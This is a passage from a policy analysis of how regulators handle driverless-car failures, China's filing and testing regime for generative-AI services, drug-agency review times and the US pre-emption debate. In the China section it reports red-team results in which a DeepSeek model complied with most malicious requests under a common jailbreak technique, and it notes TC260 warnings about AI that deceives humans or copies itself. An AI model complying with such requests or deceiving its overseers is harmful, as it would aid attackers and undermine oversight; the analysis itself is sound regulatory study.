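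Gradual growth in the number of cars would not reliably expose a shared fault like Wuhan's either. If a city has 1,000 cars that each break down once every 1,000 days, and the failures are independent, about one car is stranded each day, which a tow truck can handle. If the failures share one cause, the average is the same, but the city may have no stranded cars for 1,000 days and then 1,000 in one evening. In a small pilot fleet, the fault might not appear for years, and would do little damage if it did. A regulator could instead require the company to cut the cloud connection on a closed track and show that the cars clear the road and that passengers can reach someone.

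In December 2025, three months before the Wuhan incident, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped where they were. The trigger in Wuhan was different, but the San Francisco power cut had shown that a single event could immobilise many driverless cars at once.

Waymo's incursions were also clustered. Of the 24 that it has listed (13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn), 18 seem to have fallen on four days. A closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next, because both run the same software. This makes a single mistake more dangerous than a human driver's, but it also gives the company a chance to prevent repeats. If the first car to enter a closed lane triggered an automatic order for the others to avoid that stretch of road, the time to correction for that site would be minutes.

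None of the 24 incursions caused a collision, so they did not change the crash rate. Waymo's figures for its five cities imply about 182 injury crashes in 271 million miles, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. If every incursion had injured someone, the reduction would still have been 80%. Since nearly all the people in danger were road workers, that small change in the overall rate would have hidden a large new risk to one group.

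The Wuhan failure would be equally hard to find in crash statistics, because the police recorded no injuries. Baidu says its cars have driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel, and one evening's failure in one city barely changes an average over that distance. To notice hazards like these in time, regulators need reports of events other than crashes: entries into closed roads, failures to obey police, and how long stranded passengers wait for help.

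## What does China's filing system for generative AI check, and what does it miss?

A chatbot's bad answer is harder to detect after launch than a driverless taxi stopped in the middle of a road, because it usually reaches one person, who may not recognise it as bad. This makes checks before launch important. In China, providers and regulators test public models mostly for political, discriminatory and otherwise banned content. They test much less for harm to users, and the national standard doesn't require any test for dangerous capabilities.

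### From draft to force in four months

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. On 10 July, the CAC and six other government bodies issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The rules took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft.

The rules cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services offered through a programming interface (API). They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without filing anything. The rules also don't mention publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it.

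A service offered to the public needs a security assessment and a filing only if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." This criterion concerns how many people a service could influence, not how badly it could hurt one of them. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) warns that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially popular ones, so a company unsure whether it needs to file has good reason to do so anyway.

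After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. Penalties start with warnings and can escalate to suspension of the service. But the Interim Measures set no deadline for these steps, and the duty to report covers only illegal content and illegal use. A provider that noticed some users becoming dependent on its chatbot would not have had to report it.

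China regulated quickly partly because the government left the details for later. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the tests in February 2024, six months after the rules took effect (TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024)). By then the CAC had already approved at least 64 services. Companies had seen a preliminary version of the tests in October 2023, but it is unclear which tests the earliest services passed. China had binding duties within nine months of ChatGPT's release, but a national standard for the tests took effect more than two years after that, in November 2025 (the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025).

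### Filing and registration

A company needs a full filing if it trains its own model, alters the weights of someone else's, or runs an open model itself as a public service. It first assesses the service against the standard or pays an outside agency to do so. TC260's 2024 document requires three signatures on an in-house assessment, from the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part. One person may sign in two of these roles.

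The company then submits the assessment to the CAC's provincial office. After provincial and national reviews, the CAC adds the service to a public list and gives it a filing number, which the company must display. Yin and colleagues say the process makes developers disclose their risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, content moderation and tests for accuracy and robustness.

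A company can submit its self-assessment even if the service fails parts of it. TC260's document tells the company to record that the service partially meets the requirements, explain each failure and describe its plan to fix it. The document doesn't specify how many failures the regulator will tolerate.

Registration is a lighter process for applications that call a filed model without changing it. The local CAC office reviews the application and issues a launch number. Sabio (2026) explains in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* that this normally avoids a second review of the model's training, but the applicant still needs its own content filters, safety tests and complaints procedure. Sabio's employer sells help with registration.

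Registration saves work when the model is the main source of risk, but risk also depends on how the model is used. A wrong answer about a drug dose matters more than one about a song, even if both come from the same filed model. Registrations in May and June 2026 included a hospital's traditional-medicine assistant, a fund manager's financial adviser and Beijing's municipal hotline. The local review of each application, whose requirements vary by province, therefore has to catch hazards that the model's filing could not have covered.

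Many services must also enter their algorithms in an older, separate registry. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that it had more than 2,579 entries by August 2024, including the 188 generative AI services filed by then.

### Waiting times and the growth in filings

In February 2026 Beijing officials announced that they had cut the average filing time to two months, which they credited to one-on-one guidance for companies (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). That is close to the target for the FDA's priority vouchers and far shorter than an ordinary drug review. Beijing accounts for about 30% of the country's filed models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), but other provinces may be slower. It is also unclear when officials start counting and whether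 the average includes companies that are still waiting or gave up.

Registration isn't necessarily quicker. Sabio advises companies to allow several weeks to several months for it, including preparation, and says no national deadline applies.

The number of approved services has grown quickly. The CAC had 64 on its list by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 988 for June 2026. The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), brings the total to 1,245 at the end of October. The registration figure for 2024 in this table comes from Digital Policy Alert's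 *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*:

| End of | Filed services | New filings per month since the previous row | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 40 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 64 | 955 |

The CAC now approves more than three times as many services a month as it did in 2024. That could reflect more staff, better applications or lighter checks. Beijing credits better applications, which is plausible because providers have been able to prepare for a published list of tests since 2024. But the notice omits how many reviewers work on filings, how many companies applied and how many failed. Without a failure rate, outsiders can't tell whether the review is demanding.

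More people are also exposed to these services. Registered users exceeded 600 million by the end of 2024, and ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026) reports more than 700 million users. Beijing's leading companies alone handle 746 million model calls a day.

### What the standard tests

The T in GB/T means that the standard is recommended, so it is not legally binding by itself. Wang and colleagues explain that a company that follows a recommended standard can benefit from a presumption that it complies with the law. Companies that file therefore have a strong reason to follow the standard.

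The national standard kept the main thresholds from TC260's 2024 document:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
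| Answers to risky questions, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Before collecting training data, the provider must also sample each source, such as a website, and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The provider must look for security flaws in its code and for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

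An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The provider draws its questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it updates at least monthly. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk:

| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions in the bank | Must the refusal test cover them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned content, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information | 8 | 400 | Yes |
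| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Yes |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 | No |
| Violations of people's rights, including harm to their health or privacy | 7 | 140 | No |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 40 | No |

These minimums add up to 1,130, and the provider can choose the subjects of the other questions. Suppose it builds a bank of exactly 2,000 questions, with only the required 140 on people's rights. A model that failed all 140, including those about physical and mental health, but answered the rest acceptably would get 93%. It would pass, because the 90% threshold applies to the whole sample and not to each risk.

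A reviewer might well notice such a pattern and reject the application, but the standard's scoring would not require this. A separate minimum score for each risk would be an easy improvement.

### What 1,000 questions can find

The test measures common failures well. A model that answers 92% of the questions acceptably in the long run would pass a sample of 1,000 about 99 times in 100, while one that answers 88% acceptably would pass about three times in 100. If the questions are good, a regulator can therefore rely on a sample of this size to keep out models that often produce banned content.

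Rare failures are a different matter. If a model gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 questions, the probability of seeing it at least once in 1,000 is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

so the test would miss it about nine times in ten. By the rule of three, the provider would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Even if the failure did appear, the model could still pass, since the standard allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000.

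Even if only one in 10,000 of the 746 million daily calls in Beijing went wrong in this way, there would be about 75,000 bad answers a day. The real failure rate could be much lower, because the test questions are meant to provoke bad answers and most people ask for help with homework or emails. It could also be higher for a user who spends hours in a conversation that no test question resembles. We can't convert a test score into a hazard rate without knowing how people use the service.

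The other limitation is that models change after filing. Under the standard, providers are supposed to repeat the assessment in-house after important updates. More than 1,100 services were on the list at the end of August, and the CAC recorded a change to only one of their filings in September and October. Many of the others must have updated their models in those two months, so most updates probably don't lead to a public change in the filing. Some extensions of a service do go back to the regulator, such as a 9 November filing that extended Apple's AI features to its tablets and laptops in China (Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026)).

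### Political content

The system's requirements are strictest for political and other banned content. Providers must have at least 50 test questions for each of the eight risks in that group and for each kind of discrimination. They must also keep at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks, and update their whole list of at least 10,000 keywords weekly. The time to correction for a newly forbidden phrase could therefore be a few days, much faster than anything in drug regulation, but keyword filters work only on hazards that are identifiable from particular words.

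Calling all of this content a hazard is contentious. The listed risks include harming the national image and undermining social stability, so an accurate answer about a political scandal could count as a failure. A service can then improve its score by telling users less of the truth, so the filing system can itself harm users who want to know what happened.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that the standards reflect the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Human Rights in China adds in its *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* that developers increasingly build political requirements into the design of AI systems, so censorship no longer depends only on deleting posts afterwards.

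A provider can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The bank of questions that a general-purpose model should answer has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, ethnicity and history, and the model may refuse at most 5% of the questions sampled from it. This prevents censorship by blanket refusal, but the answers must still avoid the listed risks, so providers may train their models to give approved answers instead of refusing.

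### Illegal content and enforcement after launch

Some of the content the standard bans, such as incitement to terrorism, is illegal in many countries. Filing should reduce such content by making providers filter their training data and test their models. But the evidence from enforcement after launch is hard to interpret, because much of it may concern products that never went through filing.

In July 2026 the CAC reported on the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse. Officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI bulletin. At the end of August, the official lists contained 1,112 filed services and 731 registered applications (Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026)). If officials counted each product once, at least 12,000 of those products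 were on neither list.

This suggests that the main weakness was coverage, since a filing can't improve a product whose maker never files. But the 14,000 products were not necessarily all harmful, because the campaign also targeted failure to file or register, as Sabio notes. Some products may have had no other violation. Others may have been small tools inside larger platforms, which officials might count differently from filed services.

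The six million items are also hard to turn into a hazard rate, because we don't know how many came from filed models, how long they had been online or how many people saw them. As with drug withdrawals, the total also depends on how hard officials looked and how readily they acted.

Yin and colleagues report that prosecutors brought a criminal case against the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic content its AI generated. The threat of prison gives small firms a strong reason to filter sexual content. It may give them less reason to look for harms the law doesn't name, since they can expect no comparable punishment for missing those.

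For models that run on a phone, the regulator has tried to keep some ability to correct faults after the phone is sold. The national standard requires the user to activate the service through an official channel. The phone must keep safety logs and, when online, receive new keyword lists and security patches. Ten such services completed filing between July and October 2026. These controls don't work on a model that someone downloads and runs on a computer without the maker's software.

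### Companion services and dependence

China's later rules are the clearest evidence of a gap in the filing system. In April 2026 the CAC issued interim measures for services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. They took effect on 15 July, almost three years after the general rules.

According to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, an overview by the law firm DLA Piper, providers of companion services must assess users' emotions and dependence on the service. They must warn people about excessive use and intervene when someone shows signs of addiction or extreme emotion. They may not offer minors virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships, and they must provide a minors' mode with time limits, parental controls and reminders that the companion isn't real. Yin and colleagues add that a companion service must undergo a security assessment when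 it reaches certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, and that app stores must check that it complies before listing it.

The earlier rules covered some of these dangers. The 2023 measures required providers to keep minors from becoming addicted, and the standard requires services suitable for minors to let guardians limit use. Harm to mental health is also one of the 31 risks. But the standard has no comparable requirement to watch for dependence in adults, and a bank of separate questions is a poor way to detect it in users of any age.

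If a companion chatbot answered every message kindly and never said anything illegal, each answer would pass the assessment. The chatbot could still encourage a lonely user to talk to it for six hours a day and see fewer friends. That harm lies in the relationship as a whole, so an assessor would have to follow users for weeks to detect it.

The size threshold for security assessments is a form of staged permission, and it makes sense for hazards that depend on how many people use a product. But an AI companion with 900,000 users could harm many of them before reaching the threshold. For the risk that users become dependent on it, the hours the heaviest users spend might be a better trigger than the number of accounts.

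The new rules show that officials thought the old ones were insufficient, but not how many people companion services had harmed. The government may have acted as a precaution. It is too early to know whether the new rules work. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026, the CAC identified only one as a human-like companion service. Older companion services may already have been listed as ordinary chatbots, so this count is a poor guide to how many are in use.

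### Dangerous capabilities

TC260's 2024 document asked providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But these warnings are in its fourth chapter, and the safety assessment covers only chapters five to eight, so a provider could pass without testing for any of these risks. The 2025 national standard leaves the warnings out.

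Some of the listed risks could cover a dangerous request indirectly. A question about building a bomb, for example, might come under terrorism or under content that other laws prohibit. A cautious company may well include such questions, and may do separate testing, but the standard doesn't require either.

The thresholds would also be too low for this purpose. Giving an unacceptable answer one time in ten may be tolerable if the answer is a rude remark, but if it is a usable recipe for a weapon, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting it (1 − 0.9^10). Even at the 95% refusal rate, the chance would be 40%.

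Limits on repeated requests would help. The 2024 document told providers to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 41% of the time, which is still far too often. The national standard lets each provider choose its own limit. According to DLA Piper, Chinese rules on synthetic media also require providers to verify users' identities, for example by phone number. This makes it harder to start again with a new account. These limits and identity checks don't apply to someone running downloaded weights.

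Outside testing gives some reason to worry about the models themselves. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported on models from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers. It found that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

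The centre works for a government that competes with China, and it tested models from 2025, so newer ones may refuse more. It also tested downloaded copies without the filters around DeepSeek's own chatbot, so people using the filed service may have found it harder to misuse. But the Chinese standard also applies its 90% threshold to the model's raw output, before any filter. A model can apparently meet China's standard for the risks it lists while complying with most malicious requests of another kind. DeepSeek helped draft the national standard, so unfamiliarity with the test can't explain the result.

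The danger this creates depends on what the model can do. A weak model that agrees to write malware may produce something useless, while a strong one could give an attacker real help. As Chinese models improve, the same refusal rate becomes more dangerous, and a test that scores only the content of answers won't detect the change. A regulator would need to measure how much a model helps someone carry out a harmful task, and require a much lower failure rate where that help is substantial.

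### A repeatable test or a censorship licence?

Supporters of China's approach can point out that every provider of a covered service has to build a question bank, test its model, name the people responsible and keep records. American regulators got much less when they relied on driverless-car companies to submit safety assessments voluntarily. The Chinese test is also easy to repeat, which is valuable for software that changes often. And if Beijing's two-month figure is accurate, the process doesn't delay useful products for long.

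The regulator has also kept adding to the system. Since 2025 it has introduced labels for AI-generated content and the rules for companions, and in July 2026 TC260 issued guidelines for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. DLA Piper reports that these guidelines recommend using filed models, limiting what an agent can access and requiring confirmation before high-risk actions. These additions are consistent with the Global Institute for Tomorrow's claim that China refines its rules as deployment proceeds. The filing counts and campaign totals can't show whether people suffer less harm as a result.

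Critics see the filing system as a licence to speak, because services must file if they can influence public opinion, political risks come first on the list of risks, and a model can do badly on questions about users' health and still pass. CSET also questions how closely companies follow the standards when they are rushing to release new models. Outsiders would find this hard to check because the standards have not always been public. The government issued the national standard in April 2025 but didn't publish it until the end of June, and in December CSET still could not find the final text of two companion standards on training data and annotation.

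The evidence fits the critics' account of what the system is for, but the same procedure could serve other purposes. Regulators can use a fixed bank of questions to test a model's answers about suicide before launch in much the same way as its answers about separatism. China could require more questions about self-harm, fraud and weapons, set a separate pass mark for each, and have testers hold long conversations with companion services. It already has the offices, the forms and the legal power to refuse a filing. Filings would probably take longer, because the hardest of these tests need experts and can't rely on keywords.

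To find out whether filing reduces harm, researchers would need to know how many applicants fail and on which risks, how many serious incidents involve filed services, and how many conversations those services hold. The CAC's notices and campaign totals don't include this data. The companion rules are a good place to start. If providers now have to measure dependence among their users, the CAC could publish the results for each large service every year, and researchers could see whether the figures fell after the rules took effect.

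## Does it help to put one authority in charge?

If China added 500 questions about self-harm to its filing test, every company filing a chatbot would have to use them. In the United States, no authority sets a national entry test for driverless taxis, because the states control how cars operate on their roads. Some members of Congress want federal law to override the states' rules.

### What a single authority gains and risks

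The usual argument for one authority is that it can notice rare hazards sooner because it sees all the data. Such hazards take many miles or many patients to appear, so a regulator that sees a fifth of the data may need five times as long to notice one. A national authority also leaves companies no laxer regulator to move to, as Uber did when it moved to Arizona, and it can stop a dangerous product nationwide with one order.

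Opponents answer that a single authority's mistakes also apply everywhere. Politicians and companies that want a favourable decision need to pressure only one office. If the whole country follows one rule, nobody can compare it with another to see which works better.

When one authority decides for a whole country, its mistakes apply everywhere. Suppose a country has five equal regions, and any regulator has a 10% chance of wrongly admitting a dangerous product (the numbers are invented). A single national regulator has a 10% chance of exposing everybody. With five independent regulators, there is a 41% chance that at least one region admits the product (1 − 0.9^5), but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all of them do. On average, the product reaches a tenth of the population either way. But a regional mistake usually leaves most people unexposed while investigators work out what went wrong,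 so dividing the decision limits exposure much as a cap on fleet size does.

Extra regulators are little protection if they all rely on the same misleading information from a company. Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence the federal investigation of its 2023 crash and paid $500,000, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026).

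### Five drug agencies compared

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the whole European Union, while the American, Canadian, Japanese and Australian agencies each cover one country. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* tracked applications to all five agencies until the end of 2022 for 241 drugs approved in the United States or the European Union between 2014 and 2018.

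Japan had the shortest median review, at 9.2 months, followed by the FDA at 9.6. The EMA, which covers the most countries, took longest, at 14.1 months. But one multinational agency is limited evidence about centralisation, and the EMA's figure includes months when the agency was waiting for companies to answer its questions.

Application dates differed much more. On average, companies applied to the EMA about a month and a half after applying to the FDA. The average gap was six months for Canada, ten for Japan and 16 for Australia, although nearly half of the Australian dates were missing. Companies tended to apply sooner where they could expect more revenue. Separate regulators therefore seem to delay drugs mainly because companies apply later in some countries. A shared authority avoids much of this delay because one application to the EMA covers every member state, although national bodies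 still decide what to pay for.

Companies took 70% of the drugs to the FDA first, and drugs with little added benefit were especially likely to start there. American law lets companies choose their launch prices, which would attract them even if the FDA were strict, so this pattern doesn't show that they were seeking the laxest regulator. An American approval also doesn't allow a drug to be sold in Australia, so a lax regulator mostly endangers patients in its own country.

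We can't yet say whether faster or more centralised agencies withdraw more drugs. The study of review times did not track safety, and a simple count of withdrawals would mislead, because an agency that decides later can learn from patients in countries that approved the drug earlier. Australia typically approved a drug about a year after the FDA. Safety problems often take more than a year to appear, so the delay is only a modest advantage, but it could still keep some unsafe drugs out of Australia's withdrawal figures. A fair test would follow the same drugs in every country and record how soon each agency acted on the same hazard.

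Few of the drug withdrawals that Onakpoya traced were worldwide. Some of that disagreement between countries is reasonable, because a risky drug may be worth keeping where patients have no good alternative. In other cases, patients probably kept taking a drug that another country had rightly judged too dangerous.

Regulators can share evidence and still decide separately. In Project Orbis, agencies including Australia's and Canada's share information about new cancer drugs but assess the drugs independently. NHTSA likewise collects crash reports from every state but doesn't decide which cars may carry passengers in each state.

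### How China cleared its drug backlog

A single authority with too few staff can delay approvals across a whole country. In 2014 China's drug regulator received 8,868 applications and completed 5,261, according to *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023). Its backlog grew to 18,597 applications, about three and a half years of work at that pace.

In 2015 the regulator began a reform modelled partly on the American user fee act. It charged applicants fees to fund hiring, and its review staff grew from about 70 to about 800 by 2018. It published its criteria and let drugs with significant clinical value skip the queue of generics. It also raised the penalties for falsified data, because low fees and weak punishment had encouraged poor applications. It aimed to decide within 60 working days whether a company could begin clinical trials.

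Jia and colleagues measured the effects by comparing 109 drug categories, some of which had much larger cuts in waiting time than others. A cut of 227 days was associated with a 68% rise in the number of new drugs cleared for trials between 2018 and 2021. The categories had shown no such relationship before the reform, which makes it more likely that shorter waits caused the increase. Companies new to the market accounted for about half of the increase. Drugs within each category did not become noticeably more original, but the new companies were more willing to try biological targets that American firms had not used.

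These results are good evidence that long waits had discouraged drug development, but not evidence about safety, because the study measured trials, novelty and share prices but not adverse reactions or withdrawals. The main approval it studied was permission to begin testing on people, so a drug still had to pass its trials and a final review before going on sale.

The reform also doesn't show that centralisation works. China had a national drug regulator both before and after 2015, and the reform changed its staff, fees and procedures. By June 2026, China had a faster route to starting trials than the United States, according to BioCentury's *Where TrialBlazer puts FDA ahead — and where China still leads* (2026). The same central authority had been a bottleneck about a decade earlier.

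### A national freeze and a state ban

For driverless cars, the clearest comparison is between China's response to the Wuhan stoppage and California's response to Waymo's freeway incursions.

China's freeze on new permits stopped every company from adding cars, starting new tests or entering new cities, according to Mahoning Matters' *Autonomous vehicles run into trouble in world's largest AV market*. Three national agencies also met officials from the cities that allow robotaxis and called for a full review and closer monitoring.

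The freeze held back companies that had nothing to do with the failure, but it did little about cars already on the road. For example, if a fleet would otherwise have grown by 5% a month (an invented figure), a three-month freeze would reduce its mileage over that period by only about 9%.

Still, involving the other companies made sense, because their cars might also have depended on a connection that could fail everywhere at once. American regulators missed a similar opportunity. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee warned about driverless cars and broken traffic signals a year before the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Mahoning Matters reports that there was no federal response to the power cut, and that in April three Waymo cars blocked a street in Atlanta at a flashing red light. The faults may have been different, but after the power cut a national regulator could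 have asked every company to show how its cars handled a broken signal.

California's freeway ban was much better targeted, since it didn't restrict Waymo's competitors. It affected other states only because Waymo chose to pause its freeway service in every market, as Popa reports. That choice isn't surprising, because Waymo needs California's trust and has a reputation to protect. But Uber responded to a California order in 2016 by moving its cars to Arizona. A state order can therefore have national effects when the company is cautious, but the effects are much weaker when it isn't, which is when other states most need protection.

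A national order limited to the faulty company and the dangerous type of road would have combined the strengths of the two responses. The regulator could then have given other companies a deadline to show that their cars did not have the same fault, and let those that met it keep growing.

### The American dispute over pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress has argued about it for driverless cars since at least 2017, when a Senate committee unanimously passed the AV START Act, a bill that never became law. After the vote, senators worried that the bill's broad wording would stop states from enforcing traffic laws, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*.

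The main proposal now is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. It would set federal safety requirements, override state laws on driverless cars and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Manufacturers would have to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. An industry group that represents Waymo supports the bill, and unions oppose it.

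Waymo has expanded under both California's rules and Texas's, so differing state rules have not prevented a careful company from growing. Supporters of a single authority say these differences make it hard for companies to expand. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blames slow adoption on the states' conflicting rules and the lack of a federal standard (Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*).

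Smith's main objection is that Congress would remove the states' powers before the federal government had regulated in their place. NHTSA has only begun to develop standards for how well automated systems must drive. Smith also notes that states can order unsafe vehicles off the road, and that local rules give people some sense of control over a new technology, which reduces the chance of a severe backlash.

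He lists a dozen questions that the bill's wording leaves open, including whether a state could still keep a particular model off its roads as unroadworthy, or regulate a robotaxi service run by the manufacturer. The clause that overrides state law doesn't explicitly mention the "operation" of vehicles, so courts might have to decide whether California could still issue an order like the freeway ban. Even if the state eventually won, litigation could delay an urgent order for months.

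The bill might also leave regulators with less evidence. According to a PolicyRisk summary, it would bar some state rules requiring manufacturers to report crash data. If the ban covered California's new reporting rules and no federal rule replaced them, researchers could lose one of the few sources of mileage data from companies that don't publish it.

Differences between states also let latecomers learn from the places that went first. Washington DC still requires a human driver in driverless cars, and council member Charles Allen has proposed a permit system. He sees an advantage in being a "second mover", according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. That advantage would largely disappear if every city had to admit the cars at once.

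The case for national rules is stronger for trucks than for robotaxis, because a truck can cross several states in one journey, while a robotaxi usually stays in one metropolitan area. Congress seems to recognize this difference. The SELF DRIVE Act advanced from a House subcommittee in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11, on party lines (Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*). Debbie Dingell, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

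In May, by contrast, the House transportation committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill with rules for driverless trucks. Manufacturers would have to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The Transportation Department would have two years to write the standard, and the existing federal power to override state truck-safety laws would extend to driverless trucks. The committee left the SELF DRIVE Act out of the package.

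In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy then asked Congress for a compromise, a voluntary pilot programme whose rules would override state laws. He also wanted looser limits on fleet sizes, national data-sharing and compulsory safety management systems. A voluntary scheme could work well if companies had to publish their mileage to join. Without such conditions, it could mainly attract companies that wanted to avoid a strict state's rules.

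The division of powers is unchanged for now. According to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), the department's national strategy of September 2026 isn't binding and doesn't propose to change that division. The previous highway law was due to expire at the end of that month, but its replacement had not passed by 18 November. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that campaigners want the Democrats, who won the House in the midterms, to drop the bill. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transportation committee, says he won't start from scratch. Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first, so the next Congress will probably have to settle the question.

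### Zhang on sudden crackdowns

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that central control tends to be unstable. In *High Wire* (2024), she describes how Chinese regulation of technology companies swings between lenient and harsh. Agencies follow signals from the top leaders, who usually want growth, so they leave companies alone while problems build up. Once the leaders signal concern, agencies compete to show zeal and often go too far. Investment then falls, and the leaders relax control again.

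Her best-known example is the crackdown that began in late 2020, when regulators halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group. They later fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, then eased off as the economy weakened. In later work, Zhang argues that China's 2023 AI rules were deliberately lenient and gave the public little protection. If she is right, hazards could accumulate until an accident provokes a harsh response.

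China's treatment of robotaxis partly fits this account. The authorities let the fleets grow, then froze every company's permits after one company's failure. According to Mahoning Matters, this was the second time China had paused permits after an incident involving Baidu. The filing system for generative AI fits less well so far, because the monthly number of new filings has risen in each period since 2023, with no general halt. Zhang could reply that the severe phase has not arrived yet.

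Policy swings in decentralised countries too. The FDA began awarding priority vouchers in 2025 and had stopped by the following May. A sudden change can be justified, since any policy of early release depends on a regulator that reacts strongly to bad evidence. The danger in Zhang's account is a reaction out of proportion to the evidence. A regulator can reduce that risk by stating which faults justify a stop and what a company must prove to end it. China did not make these conditions clear for robotaxis.

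### Power to permit and power to stop

China's regulation of driverless cars is less centralised than it looks. Smith points out that, under current Chinese law, a company must negotiate with each city where it wants to run cars without a safety driver. Cities therefore help decide who may start, while the national government can stop new permits everywhere. The SELF DRIVE Act would move the United States towards the opposite arrangement. It would limit the states' power to keep cars out but would not create a quick national way to stop them.

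The evidence, which comes from only a few cases, favours giving a national authority the power to stop deployments. In the break-even rule, a national stop order shortens *D* for everybody, including people in states whose officials haven't noticed the hazard. Waymo's freeway fault, for example, was probably as dangerous in Arizona as in California. Waymo paused voluntarily, though, so the lack of a national order may have done little harm this time.

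More than one office could have the power to order a national stop. Suppose five state regulators watch the same fleet, and each has a 20% chance of recognising a real hazard in a given month (again, the numbers are invented). If their judgements are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one recognises it. But if each also has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 10%. Congress could let any state's emergency order apply nationally for two weeks while NHTSA decided whether to extend or cancel it. A false alarm would then stop service for two weeks at most, and a company could not escape a justified order by moving its cars to another state.

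The case for giving one national authority the power to permit deployment is weaker. It would save companies from repeated applications, which the European drug agency shows can matter. But a national permit also exposes the whole country to the regulator's mistakes and lets political pressure focus on one agency. The White House influenced which companies received the FDA's vouchers, and the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promises to help developers build "at the Speed of Trump". States face such pressure too, as Arizona's efforts to attract Uber showed, but a governor can open roads in only one state.

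A national minimum standard would be a reasonable compromise. Every company would have to meet it and report its mileage and crashes to NHTSA, and states could require more or wait for results from elsewhere. Companies would lose some time meeting different state requirements, but regulators could still compare them.

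## Do these findings carry over to general-purpose AI models?

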